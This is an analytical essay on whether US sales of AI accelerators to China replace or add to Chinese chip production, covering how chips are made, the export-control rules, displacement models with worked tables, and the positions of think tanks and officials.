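# Fungibility of chip production capacity under export controls

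## How accelerators are made and what the export controls cover

Production capacity is fungible to the extent that the factories, machines and materials used for one product can be used for another. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's purchases of accelerators, the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the equipment and components it could use to make its own. The US has loosened these restrictions at times. In August 2025, for example, it approved sales of one Nvidia accelerator, the H20 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). When such sales resume, China's own chip factories may lose work to the imports, carry on as before, or switch to other products, such as phone chips.

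People who agree on the facts of the trade disagree about whether American sales take business from Chinese chipmakers. Trump administration officials defended the H20 sales by saying they would deny a market to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of accelerators, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. The think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) counters that American sales take little from Huawei and its Chinese rivals, because they cannot make enough accelerators to fill the market anyway. People also disagree about whether a chip made for a Chinese customer uses factory capacity that would otherwise have served an American one. Both disputes depend on what goes into an accelerator and which part is scarce.

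### From wafer to finished chip

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others) prints many copies of one circuit on the wafer, then cuts it into individual pieces called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. Its computing power depends partly on the foundry's process, or "node", which sets how densely transistors fit together. A smaller number of nanometres (nm) in a node's name means a denser process. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest practical logic die at about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power place several dies in one chip.

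Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. In the simplest model, defects fall at random with an average density *D*, and a die of area *A* works with probability e^(−*DA*). Yield therefore drops exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI sees this as the likely reason Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres in its Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950 of 2026. If the density were 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), about 26 percent of the larger dies would work and about 45 percent of the smaller ones. A wafer of the smaller dies would therefore give about 70 percent more usable silicon.

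Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to keep their fast logic dies from waiting for data. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and wiring them together vertically. A stack usually holds 8 to 12 dies, according to the industry site SemiWiki. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia accelerator.

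Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks by setting them side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. The interposer is needed because an ordinary circuit board cannot carry the thousands of short connections between them. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator uses it to combine two logic dies with eight HBM stacks, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Making interposers is more like making chips than like traditional packaging, so this step needs its own specialised factory capacity. Packaging defects are also expensive, because they can ruin working logic dies and HBM stacks.

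The whole sequence takes months. When the Department of Commerce cut Huawei off from overseas foundries in May 2020, it allowed 120 days for shipping chips already in production, according to its press release *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. That grace period is a legal allowance, so it indicates production time only roughly. Because production takes months, a customer who cancels an order changes the supply of finished accelerators only after the wafers already in process have been completed.

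Nvidia designs its accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging. The HBM comes from a market dominated by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Huawei's domestic supply chain also relies on other companies, with SMIC, China's leading foundry, for logic and the memory makers CXMT and XMC for HBM.

That domestic chain is young, which complicates the evidence on Chinese production. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. IFP reported in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei accelerator had found such foreign parts, which Huawei had stockpiled before the US tightened its export controls. Huawei's sales in those years are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories could make by themselves. The stockpile also affects displacement,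 in which an imported accelerator replaces a domestic one that would otherwise have been made and used. If the domestic chip would have used a stockpiled TSMC die, the import leaves that die in storage and frees no time on a Chinese production line.

### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the American rules. They work mainly by requiring sellers to apply for licences, which the agency refuses by default for the most sensitive sales to China. The rules can also bind foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung. Under the "foreign direct product" principle, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, and almost every advanced chip factory uses some.

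**Finished chips.** Controls before 2022 had mostly targeted named companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, restricted exports of advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to China as a whole. Its stated purpose was to keep their processing power from being used for Chinese military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, which fit under the limits because the speed of the link between chips was cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the agency revised the thresholds to catch such chips, having learned that they could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had already restricted. The new thresholds were based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly its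 performance relative to the area of its silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with them.

**Chipmaking equipment.** A ban on finished chips does little if the buyer can acquire the machines to make them. The October 2022 package therefore also covered equipment sales to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the thresholds: logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, and flash storage chips with 128 or more layers. License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while the agency reviewed those for factories owned by multinational companies case by case. It added more equipment to the controls in October 2023, and the US government negotiated with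 Japan and the Netherlands, home to other leading toolmakers, to align their controls.

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced further controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool. The stated aims were to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair its domestic chip industry. The controls partly targeted multipatterning, the repeated printing of a layer, which has let SMIC make 7 nm chips on older lithography machines. Gaps remained in the controls. In September 2025, for example, CXMT was still not on the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations that need special licences, and the Congressional Research Service observed that it could go on buying American equipment.

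Until the end of 2024, Chinese designers could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad in large volumes and attach it to their own logic dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed that route, with the stated aim to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". It controls stacks with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which at the time covered every HBM stack in production. Stacks below 3.3 can qualify for an exception on strict conditions. CSIS expected that, in practice, some Chinese buyers outside AI could still get HBM2, a type dating from 2016, but not newer types.

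The chip controls, rather than the memory control, apply to HBM already packaged with a processor. An accelerator licensed for sale to China therefore brings in memory that a Chinese accelerator designer could not legally buy separately.

**Foundry services.** A country can also obtain advanced chips by sending its designs to a foreign foundry. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but Huawei continued to design chips with American software and have them made overseas. The May 2020 rule required a licence to make these chips when a foundry used American equipment and knew they were bound for Huawei. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei later evaded the rule by using two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, as fronts to obtain Ascend logic dies from TSMC.

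The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this kind of deception in January 2025. A foundry often cannot tell from a design file how powerful the finished product will be, and a customer may lie. The rule therefore presumes that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry can rebut the presumption if the US government has approved or authorised the designer, or if either the foundry (when it packages the chip outside China) or an approved packaging company attests that the final product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An earlier warning threshold of 50 billion had proved too high, since chips below it could still exceed the performance limits.

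### Three levels of fungibility

Whether one kind of capacity can replace another depends on whether the capacity is on a factory line, in a data centre or divided among a foundry's customers.

On a factory line, fungibility means that the same equipment and materials can make different products. For example, wafer capacity at a given node can be used for accelerator dies or phone processors. In Huawei's 2026 range, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT share a compute die and differ in their memory, so Huawei can decide late which of the two a die will become. Memory is less fungible. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's stockpile of Samsung HBM was largely of an older type that does not suit the 950DT, and expects it to go into more 910Cs instead. At the start of 2026, CXMT could make ordinary low-power DRAM in quantity, but its HBM output was still small. Many of the etching and deposition tools for 7 nm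 chips can plausibly serve a 28 nm line, which is why the American rules are based on the end use and end user as well as the machine.

In a data centre, accelerators are fungible if one can do another's work. The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent, which is the rated arithmetic performance of one Nvidia H100. It measures only arithmetic, which is often not what limits a chip's performance. The H20 has weak arithmetic but strong memory, so it suits inference (running finished models) much better than training. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak low-precision arithmetic performance of the Ascend 950DT but only twice its memory bandwidth. Two 950DTs might therefore replace one B300 on a task limited by memory bandwidth, if the software permits, but about seven would be needed when arithmetic is the limit.

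A foundry's capacity is fungible between two customers when the foundry can use it for either one's order. IFP's example is the B30A, a reduced version of the B300 that Nvidia was planning for China. The B300 has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and the B30A would have had one die and four stacks, so two B30As would use about the same silicon and memory as one B300. IFP calls these inputs "rivalrous", but buyers compete for them only when supply is short. TSMC and the memory makers can serve both customers if they have room to expand. Otherwise, capacity that would have made chips for one buyer is diverted to chips for the other.

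### The smallest input and the displaced share

Every accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging together, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Let *L* be the number of working logic dies available in some period, *H* the number of HBM stacks and *P* the packaging capacity, and let *l*, *h* and *p* be the amounts of each that one chip needs. The number of finished chips is then

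*N* = min(*L*/*l*, *H*/*h*, *P*/*p*).

The input with the smallest ratio is the binding input. *L* is itself a product: wafers started, times dies per wafer, times yield.

In one year, a country might have 240,000 working logic dies, 480,000 HBM stacks and packaging capacity for 90,000 chips. If each accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks, the country has enough logic for 120,000 accelerators but enough memory for only 60,000, so it can make 60,000. Another logic wafer plant would not raise output. In 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, attributed the industry-wide shortage of AI chips to a lack of CoWoS packaging capacity, as Shilov reported in *TSMC* (2023). A designer can sometimes get around a shortage by changing which inputs the chip uses. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this with the 950PR, which probably uses a slower, more plentiful memory in place of HBM.

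Now let the country import accelerators with a combined computing power of *M*, and let *d* be the share of *M* that displaces domestic chips. Domestic output falls by *dM*, and the country's net gain in computing power is

*M* − *dM* = (1 − *d*)*M*.

Released capacity is the wafers, memory and packaging that would have gone into the *dM* of domestic computing power no longer produced, and it can be used for other products. At *d* = 0, the country adds every imported chip to its own output and releases no capacity. At *d* = 1, it gains no computing power, but it releases the capacity needed to make as much computing power as it imports.

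Suppose each of the 60,000 domestic chips is worth half an H100-equivalent, for a domestic total of 30,000, and the country imports another 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic output (H100-equivalents) | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Imports (H100-equivalents) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total (H100-equivalents) | 40,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 |
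| Domestic chips no longer made | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Logic dies released | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| HBM stacks released | 0 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Packaging released (chips) | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The computing power gained and the computing power displaced add up to *M*. Opponents of exports count the same chips twice if they treat all of the imports as extra Chinese computing power and also warn that the imports free Chinese factories for other work. Supporters make the same mistake if they expect the imports to replace Huawei's chips one for one and also credit them with relieving China's shortage. If China puts the freed inputs back into accelerators, and uses those too, the imports have displaced nothing and *d* is zero.

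Released inputs also differ in value. In this example, the country already had 120,000 logic dies it could not use because it lacked memory, so the 40,000 freed at *d* = 1 only add to a surplus. The 160,000 HBM stacks are the scarce input, and few products other than accelerators need them.

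## Whether imported chips replace Chinese chips or add to them

Supporters and opponents of American chip sales disagree mainly about *d*, the share of imports that displaces domestic accelerators. Supporters expect Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's, which would make *d* high, either immediately or within a few years. Opponents expect Chinese factories to keep making as many accelerators as they can, which would put *d* near zero. Neither side has measured *d*, and both infer it from their beliefs about Huawei's supply, its customers and the Chinese government.

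### The case for replacement

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, the best accelerator of the generation before Blackwell and about six times as powerful as the H20. Four days later, White House AI adviser David Sacks said the aim was to "take market share away from Huawei" by selling China "lagging" chips, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

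Jensen Huang was the best-known advocate of this view. In October 2025 Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking that a good idea (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*). *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, an article in the newsletter Culpium, sets out the strongest form of Huang's reasoning before rejecting it. The argument is that companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent need accelerators to compete in AI, and if they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei or smaller Chinese designers. They can accept worse chips because their domestic competitors have nothing better. Huawei can then spend the revenue on research and factories, improve its chips and sell more of them. If Nvidia can sell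 in China, the same companies will buy from Nvidia, and Huawei will lose that revenue.

Potential H200 sales to China are large relative to Huawei's own AI chip revenue. Transport Topics cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that these sales could be worth $10 billion a year. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a newsletter article hostile to the controls.

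The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, adds that Nvidia would spend its Chinese revenue on developing its next chips. For that reason ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supports the sales but opposes the 25 percent fee that the administration attached to them. It also argues that developers who leave CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its chips, may never return, because switching platforms causes expensive delays. CUDA works directly with the most popular machine-learning frameworks, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, natively supports Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. Huawei would also learn from developers who switched, because skilled users find faults and show a designer what to fix. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, quoted by Rhodium Group, described the aim as getting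 Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

On this view, an American ban protects Huawei much as a Chinese tariff on Nvidia would. Castro (2025), in *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move*, wrote that blocking Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 would have created openings for Chinese competitors. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that China will develop its own capacity more effectively if it cannot get American chips. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argues that the controls have already had this effect. Once Huawei has improved its chips by selling to Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's, it could compete with Nvidia in other countries.

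### The sliding scale

A policy of displacing Huawei's chips requires exporting chips that Chinese buyers prefer. A fixed performance limit on exports cannot guarantee this for long, because Huawei's chips may eventually exceed it. Rhodium Group calls the fixed limits of the Biden years "freeze-in-place" and contrasts them with a "sliding scale", under which the United States permits exports of better chips as Chinese chips improve. The sliding scale rests on the old export-control principle of foreign availability, that withholding a product achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, describing the H200 decision as a return to how Washington managed technology exports for decades.

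The limit on chip exports to China can be tied to Huawei's best chip or to the best American chip. Rhodium Group describes a limit that rises with Huawei's progress, while the plan White House officials described to Albergotti would keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the state of the art. The two rules permit similar chips as long as Huawei keeps pace with Nvidia. If Huawei falls behind, only the 18-month limit keeps rising.

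Nvidia's H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei does not plan to match it until the end of 2027, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). An export limit tied to the best single Chinese chip would therefore have excluded the H200, but officials compared whole systems. According to Transport Topics, they judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 already offered similar power by linking 384 of the weaker 910Cs. IFP calls this comparison misleading because buyers can link Nvidia's chips into larger clusters too. IFP would instead compare performance per dollar and the number of systems each company can make.

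Rhodium Group pointed out that the sliding scale gives China an added incentive to fund Huawei. If every advance by Huawei leads Washington to release a better Nvidia chip, the funding improves both the domestic and the imported chips China can get. After the bans of the past three years, Chinese developers also have reason to keep a domestic alternative ready. Rhodium Group expected this hedging to continue unless the United States dropped its controls entirely, which it thought unlikely.

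The sliding scale covers finished chips, and many of its supporters want to keep the controls on chipmaking equipment. ITIF (2025) argued in May that coordinated equipment controls would slow China far more effectively than blanket bans on chips. IFP, which opposes the chip sales, wants tighter equipment controls.

### The case for addition

IFP's claim that Huawei makes too few chips to lose business to Nvidia depends on demand for Huawei's chips exceeding supply. In that case, a company that obtains H200s may no longer buy Huawei's chips, but another company will buy them instead. Huawei sells as many chips as before, and China has the H200s as well.

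In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, checked whether this depends on low estimates of Chinese output. He assumed that Huawei would make twice as many accelerators in 2025 as the highest public estimate and would increase production quickly afterwards. Even then, Huawei fell far short of demand. McGuire expects the shortage to worsen because the computing power that new models need is growing exponentially, while Chinese output is growing roughly linearly. On these figures, three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year until at least 2028.

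Chinese buyers have mostly behaved as if chips were scarce. Premier Li Qiang and the chief executive of the AI company DeepSeek have named the lack of chips as a constraint, according to CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, say that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia. ITIF, by contrast, says that China has about a quarter of the world's computing capacity and that a boom in data-centre construction has left a surplus. If Chinese companies had all the accelerators they wanted, imports would displace domestic ones. But ITIF also reports strong Chinese demand for the H200, so any surplus probably does not consist of the chips that leading developers want.

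IFP also expects the Chinese government to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington does. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the controls. Culpium counts hundreds of billions of dollars of spending over at least 25 years, and concludes that lack of access to foreign chips never drove this effort. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, claims to lead a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. The week Trump approved the H200, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in new incentives for its chipmakers. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, one of the CFR experts, expects Beijing to buy American chips now so it can learn from them and build its own later.

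Opponents also doubt that American chips create lasting dependence. Just Security argues that an electric utility can raise its prices or cut a customer off, but a company that has bought an accelerator can keep running it. Its developers may start with CUDA and gradually adopt Chinese software on the same hardware.

Imports can also replace chips that China would have obtained from the United States by other routes. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, notes that Chinese developers already smuggle Nvidia chips and rent them in countries such as Malaysia. If H200 sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many would probably replace those. Let *s* be the share of imports that does so. The net gain in computing power available to Chinese developers is then

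(1 − *d* − *s*)*M*.

When *s* is high, licensed sales add little to Chinese computing power even though Huawei loses no customers. A small gain in computing power therefore does not prove that Huawei has lost customers.

### Output this year and investment over several years

The two sides are largely talking about different periods. IFP and McGuire consider what Chinese factories can produce in the next year or two with mostly existing equipment, while ITIF and Huang consider what Huawei will invest and learn over a longer period. Imports could leave every Chinese production line fully used this year and still reduce the number of lines built for later years.

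The imaginary country from the previous section makes 30,000 H100-equivalents a year and imports another 10,000. Without imports, its output would grow by 30 percent a year. The table compares two guesses about how far imports slow that growth, one to 20 percent and the other to 29 percent.

| Year | Output without imports | Output if growth slows to 20% | Displaced | Output if growth slows to 29% | Displaced |
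|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 39,000 | 36,000 | 3,000 | 38,700 | 300 |
| 3 | 50,700 | 43,200 | 7,500 | 49,900 | 800 |
| 4 | 65,900 | 51,800 | 14,100 | 64,400 | 1,500 |

In both cases *d* is zero in the first year, as IFP expects. If growth slows to 20 percent, the country loses more domestic output in the fourth year than it imports, and *d* is about 0.6 over the four years. If growth slows to 29 percent, *d* is about 0.06. The long-run dispute is about how much imports slow the growth of Chinese production. ITIF asserts that imports slow it and IFP asserts that they hardly do, but neither estimates the size of the effect.

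IFP's scenarios assume that imported chips displace no Chinese production, so they can't show whether displacement would occur. Its report on Blackwell exports presents nine scenarios, from a complete ban to very large sales, and all nine set Chinese production in 2026 at 167,000 B300-equivalents. IFP obtained that number by averaging two estimates of Huawei's output and adding 50% for other Chinese designers. Its H200 report keeps the same assumption.

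Assuming that Chinese production is fixed makes little difference over a single year. In the smallest of the scenarios with legal exports, China buys about 1.1 million B300-equivalents, nearly seven times its own production. Even if those imports stopped all Chinese production, *d* could not exceed 0.15, and the American lead in new computing power would be about 4.6 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. But a one-year projection leaves out the slower growth on which the replacement argument depends.

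The importance of the later years depends partly on how fast AI advances. According to Brookings, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman argued in a January 2026 article that much of chip policy depends on whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. If it accelerates, extra computing power for China in the next few years could matter more than a weaker Huawei in the 2030s, and Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls. If it levels off, the long-run effect on Huawei matters more.

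### Whether losing customers slows a maker that is short of supply

A company that cannot fill its orders can lose some of them without selling less. Suppose Chinese buyers want 50,000 H100-equivalents a year and domestic factories can make 30,000. The first 20,000 imports fill the gap and displace nothing. If imports reach 30,000, buyers need only 20,000 chips from domestic makers, who lose 10,000 in sales. *d* is then one third, because 10,000 of the 30,000 imports displaced domestic chips. The example assumes that a buyer who cannot get an Nvidia chip will take a Huawei one. Some would rather wait or rent abroad, so Huawei probably has fewer unfilled orders than total demand for computing power suggests.

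The size of the sales therefore matters a lot. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, treated quantity as the main issue in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025. Phillips-Robins likewise distinguishes between a few hundred thousand H200s and several million. White House officials told Albergotti that too few H200s would reach China for its cloud companies to threaten American ones abroad. But sales that small would also take little business from Huawei. To hurt Huawei's sales in the near term, the United States would have to export enough chips to end most of the Chinese shortage, which is the outcome opponents fear.

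Imports might reduce what Huawei earns on each chip before they reduce how many it sells. IFP estimates that the H200 offers about 16 percent more processing power per dollar than the 910C and 32 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei would have to cut the 910C's price by about 14 percent to match the H200 on processing power and 24 percent to match it on bandwidth. It would face this pressure only if buyers could get H200s. While licences keep H200s scarce, companies still waiting for them will pay Huawei's price.

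Lower revenue would slow Huawei only to the extent that a lack of money limits it. Its suppliers currently lack equipment that the United States and its allies refuse to sell, and more revenue would not let them buy it. Lower revenue would still have some effect, probably a delayed one, because money can pay for chip design, software and research at Chinese toolmakers.

This creates a difficulty for people who want to combine chip sales with strict equipment controls. Phillips-Robins thinks that luring away Huawei's customers would work best alongside tougher limits on equipment. Those limits would hurt Huawei, but they would also hold Chinese output further below demand, so more imports could add to China's supply without replacing Chinese chips. Imports would replace the most Chinese chips if the equipment controls failed and Chinese factories caught up with demand. At a CFR briefing, one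 speaker doubted that China could make a chip dramatically better than the H200 within the next decade. If the speaker is right, Chinese factories would have to make far more chips to catch up.

The replacement argument is stronger for software, because even when chips are scarce, some customers help Huawei improve its software more than others. If Nvidia supplies DeepSeek and Alibaba, Huawei may sell the same number of chips to government offices that do much less to improve its software. IFP concedes in a footnote that a complete ban could lead Beijing to direct Huawei's chips to the expert laboratories for this reason. It replies that Beijing already does so, citing DeepSeek, which owned Nvidia chips but failed to complete a training run after the government made it work with Huawei's. IFP adds that better software won't help Huawei much if it cannot make enough chips to run it. That last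 point is strong for the next few years but weaker after that, since software written now will still be useful if production grows later.

Chinese companies may not choose only one supplier. Heim said the large cloud companies buy both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips because they do not know when the US government will cut them off again. As long as they buy both, Huawei gets less practice working with skilled users than it would without Nvidia's sales, but it still gets some.

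### Whether procurement mandates protect Huawei

The Chinese government has several ways to steer buyers towards domestic chips. Rhodium Group lists "Autonomous and Controllable" criteria for important supply chains, cybersecurity and data-security measures, and energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically bar the H20. IFP also cites bans on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, such as the one Beijing imposed on the American memory maker Micron in 2023. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), the Financial Times reported in December 2025 on a planned approval process that would require buyers to justify their H200 purchases.

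If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, such rules add nothing to its sales. They matter when domestic supply approaches demand, or when buyers would rather go without chips than use Huawei's, so they are more relevant to the long-run argument than to the short-run one. In the example above, reserving 30,000 H100-equivalents of demand for domestic makers would limit imports to 20,000, and *d* would stay at zero however many chips Nvidia offered. Investors in Chinese factories could also count on those sales years ahead, which weakens the claim that imports discourage investment. Huawei would also have less need to match Nvidia's prices.

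Such protection has limits, because companies that must use worse chips fall behind, as DeepSeek's failed training run suggests. According to Rhodium Group, China's leaders want self-reliance but worry that heavy intervention would slow the country's AI developers. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly lobbied for access to the H200. IFP itself expects Beijing to relax any ban once Huawei has sold all its chips, because domestic production cannot meet demand. The mandates can therefore protect most of Huawei's sales without excluding Nvidia. They help Huawei's software less, because making a company buy the chips is easier than making its best engineers work on them.

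Officials and analysts disagree about why Beijing has been reluctant to accept American chips. Administration officials told Albergotti that the reluctance showed the Communist Party shared their view that imports would weaken the incentive to build domestic alternatives. McGuire thinks the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. Both explanations are plausible, and Chinese officials may have had both motives. If Beijing were convinced that imports could only add to its computing power, it would have little reason to restrict them except as a bargaining move, so its reluctance is some evidence that it fears imports would displace Chinese chips in the long run. The reluctance is poor evidence that the American policy works, however, because chips that Beijing keeps out cannot displace Chinese ones. Sacks acknowledged this in December 2025, when he said that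 the Chinese government had "figured that out".

### What each side would have to see

The view that imported chips add to Chinese chips would be weaker if Huawei had unsold accelerators, or if SMIC left suitable production lines idle, while Nvidia's chips were entering China in large numbers. Delays to planned factories would also count against it if weak demand caused them rather than a lack of equipment. It would also be weaker if leading Chinese laboratories stopped adapting their models to Huawei's chips once they could buy enough from Nvidia.

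Supporters of the sales would have to reconsider if large imports continued for several years while Huawei kept selling every chip it could make, its suppliers expanded as planned and Chinese developers kept improving Huawei's software. A few months of sales would not be enough evidence, because Chinese companies invest according to what they expect Washington to allow. After repeated reversals, they may ignore a brief opening that they would respond to if they believed it would last.

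Market share, which both Huang and Sacks have cited, is a poor test of whether Chinese chips are replacing imported ones. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips in China and its rivals sell 5. If export controls cut Nvidia's sales to 5 and its rivals still sell 5, Nvidia's share falls from 95 to 50 percent although no customer has moved to a rival. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, made this point about Huang's figures in 2025. Huawei's rising revenue is just as ambiguous, because both a protected market and greater production capacity would raise it.

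## Whether imports free Chinese factories for phones, exports or military chips

If imports displace some Chinese accelerators, the factories that would have made them can make other chips. An American sale meant to hurt Huawei's accelerator business might then help its phone business or increase the supply of chips to the Chinese armed forces.

Few people have made this argument in print, and those who have wrote mostly about exports. McGuire came closest in December 2025, when he argued that large H200 imports would let China equip data centres abroad, either with the American chips or with "Chinese AI chips that it can now afford to export". David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, warned more broadly in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that maximising chip sales to China could help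 its companies "export Chinese AI infrastructure to third countries". Neither described a production line switching from accelerators to another product.

It is therefore an inference that imported accelerators free wafers for phones or weapons, though something similar has happened with other foreign chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei was getting networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC, partly through shell companies. They wrote that "this frees up capacity at SMIC" for accelerators. An imported H200 could free capacity for phones in the same way if it led Huawei to make fewer Ascends.

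For that to happen, imports must displace domestic accelerators, meaning *d* is above zero. The displaced accelerators must also have used an input that the other product needs, and companies or the government must choose to move that input to the other product rather than leave it idle or put it back into accelerators.

Imports can free an input for other products only if those products also use it, which rules out much of what an Ascend contains. Phones do not use HBM, so a finished stack left over from an Ascend can only go into another accelerator. DRAM wafers are more flexible, because a memory maker such as CXMT can still turn them into phone memory if it has not begun making them into HBM.

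Procurement mandates could also keep imports from displacing domestic chips. According to Domino Theory, the Chinese government has considered making technology companies that buy H200s commit to buying domestic chips as well.

### Phone processors

Freed wafers would most likely go to phones, because SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin phone processors and its Ascend dies on the same advanced lines. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that the first of these Kirins appeared in the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023. SMIC made it on N+2, its second 7 nm process. The 2024 Mate 70 Pro used a processor made on the same process, with a die 15 percent larger, according to a teardown cited by Fortune (2024).

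A factory can switch a line between two products made on the same process without new machines. Each design needs its own set of photomasks, the patterned plates used to print the layers of a chip. Huawei already has masks for both Kirin and Ascend chips, so SMIC can start Kirin wafers instead of Ascend ones. SMIC would still need months to make the extra phone processors. A new product would take much longer, because engineers would first have to design and test it and order its masks.

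The line could also make less advanced chips. Industry sources told CSIS that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment when switching between 10 nm and 14 nm processes. But a company short of 7 nm capacity has little reason to use that capacity for chips that older lines can make.

Die size and yield determine how many working phone processors a freed wafer can produce. The table applies the random-defect model from the first section to a 300-millimetre wafer, excluding incomplete dies at the edge. The size of the phone processor and the defect densities are assumptions.

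| Chips for which one wafer yields enough logic dies | 0.2 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processors (one die of 110 mm²) | 465 | 334 |
| Ascend 910C (two dies of 665 mm²) | 11 | 1.4 |
| Ascend 950 (two dies of 400 mm²) | 32 | 10 |

Each 910C that Huawei does not make leaves room for about 44 phone processors at the lower defect density and about 230 at the higher. For the Ascend 950, which has smaller dies, the figures are about 14 and 34. Each displaced accelerator therefore leaves room for fewer phone processors as Huawei moves to smaller dies and SMIC improves its yields.

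The best evidence that Huawei does make less of one product to make more of the other comes from early 2024. *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production* (Potkin and Zhu, Reuters) cited people familiar with the matter who said that one facility made both Ascend and Kirin chips and that low yields limited its output. Huawei put Ascends first and slowed production of the Mate 60, although the phone was selling so well that buyers complained of month-long waits. The bottleneck also affected an Ascend-based driver-assistance computer, and Chinese carmakers had to delay flagship models.

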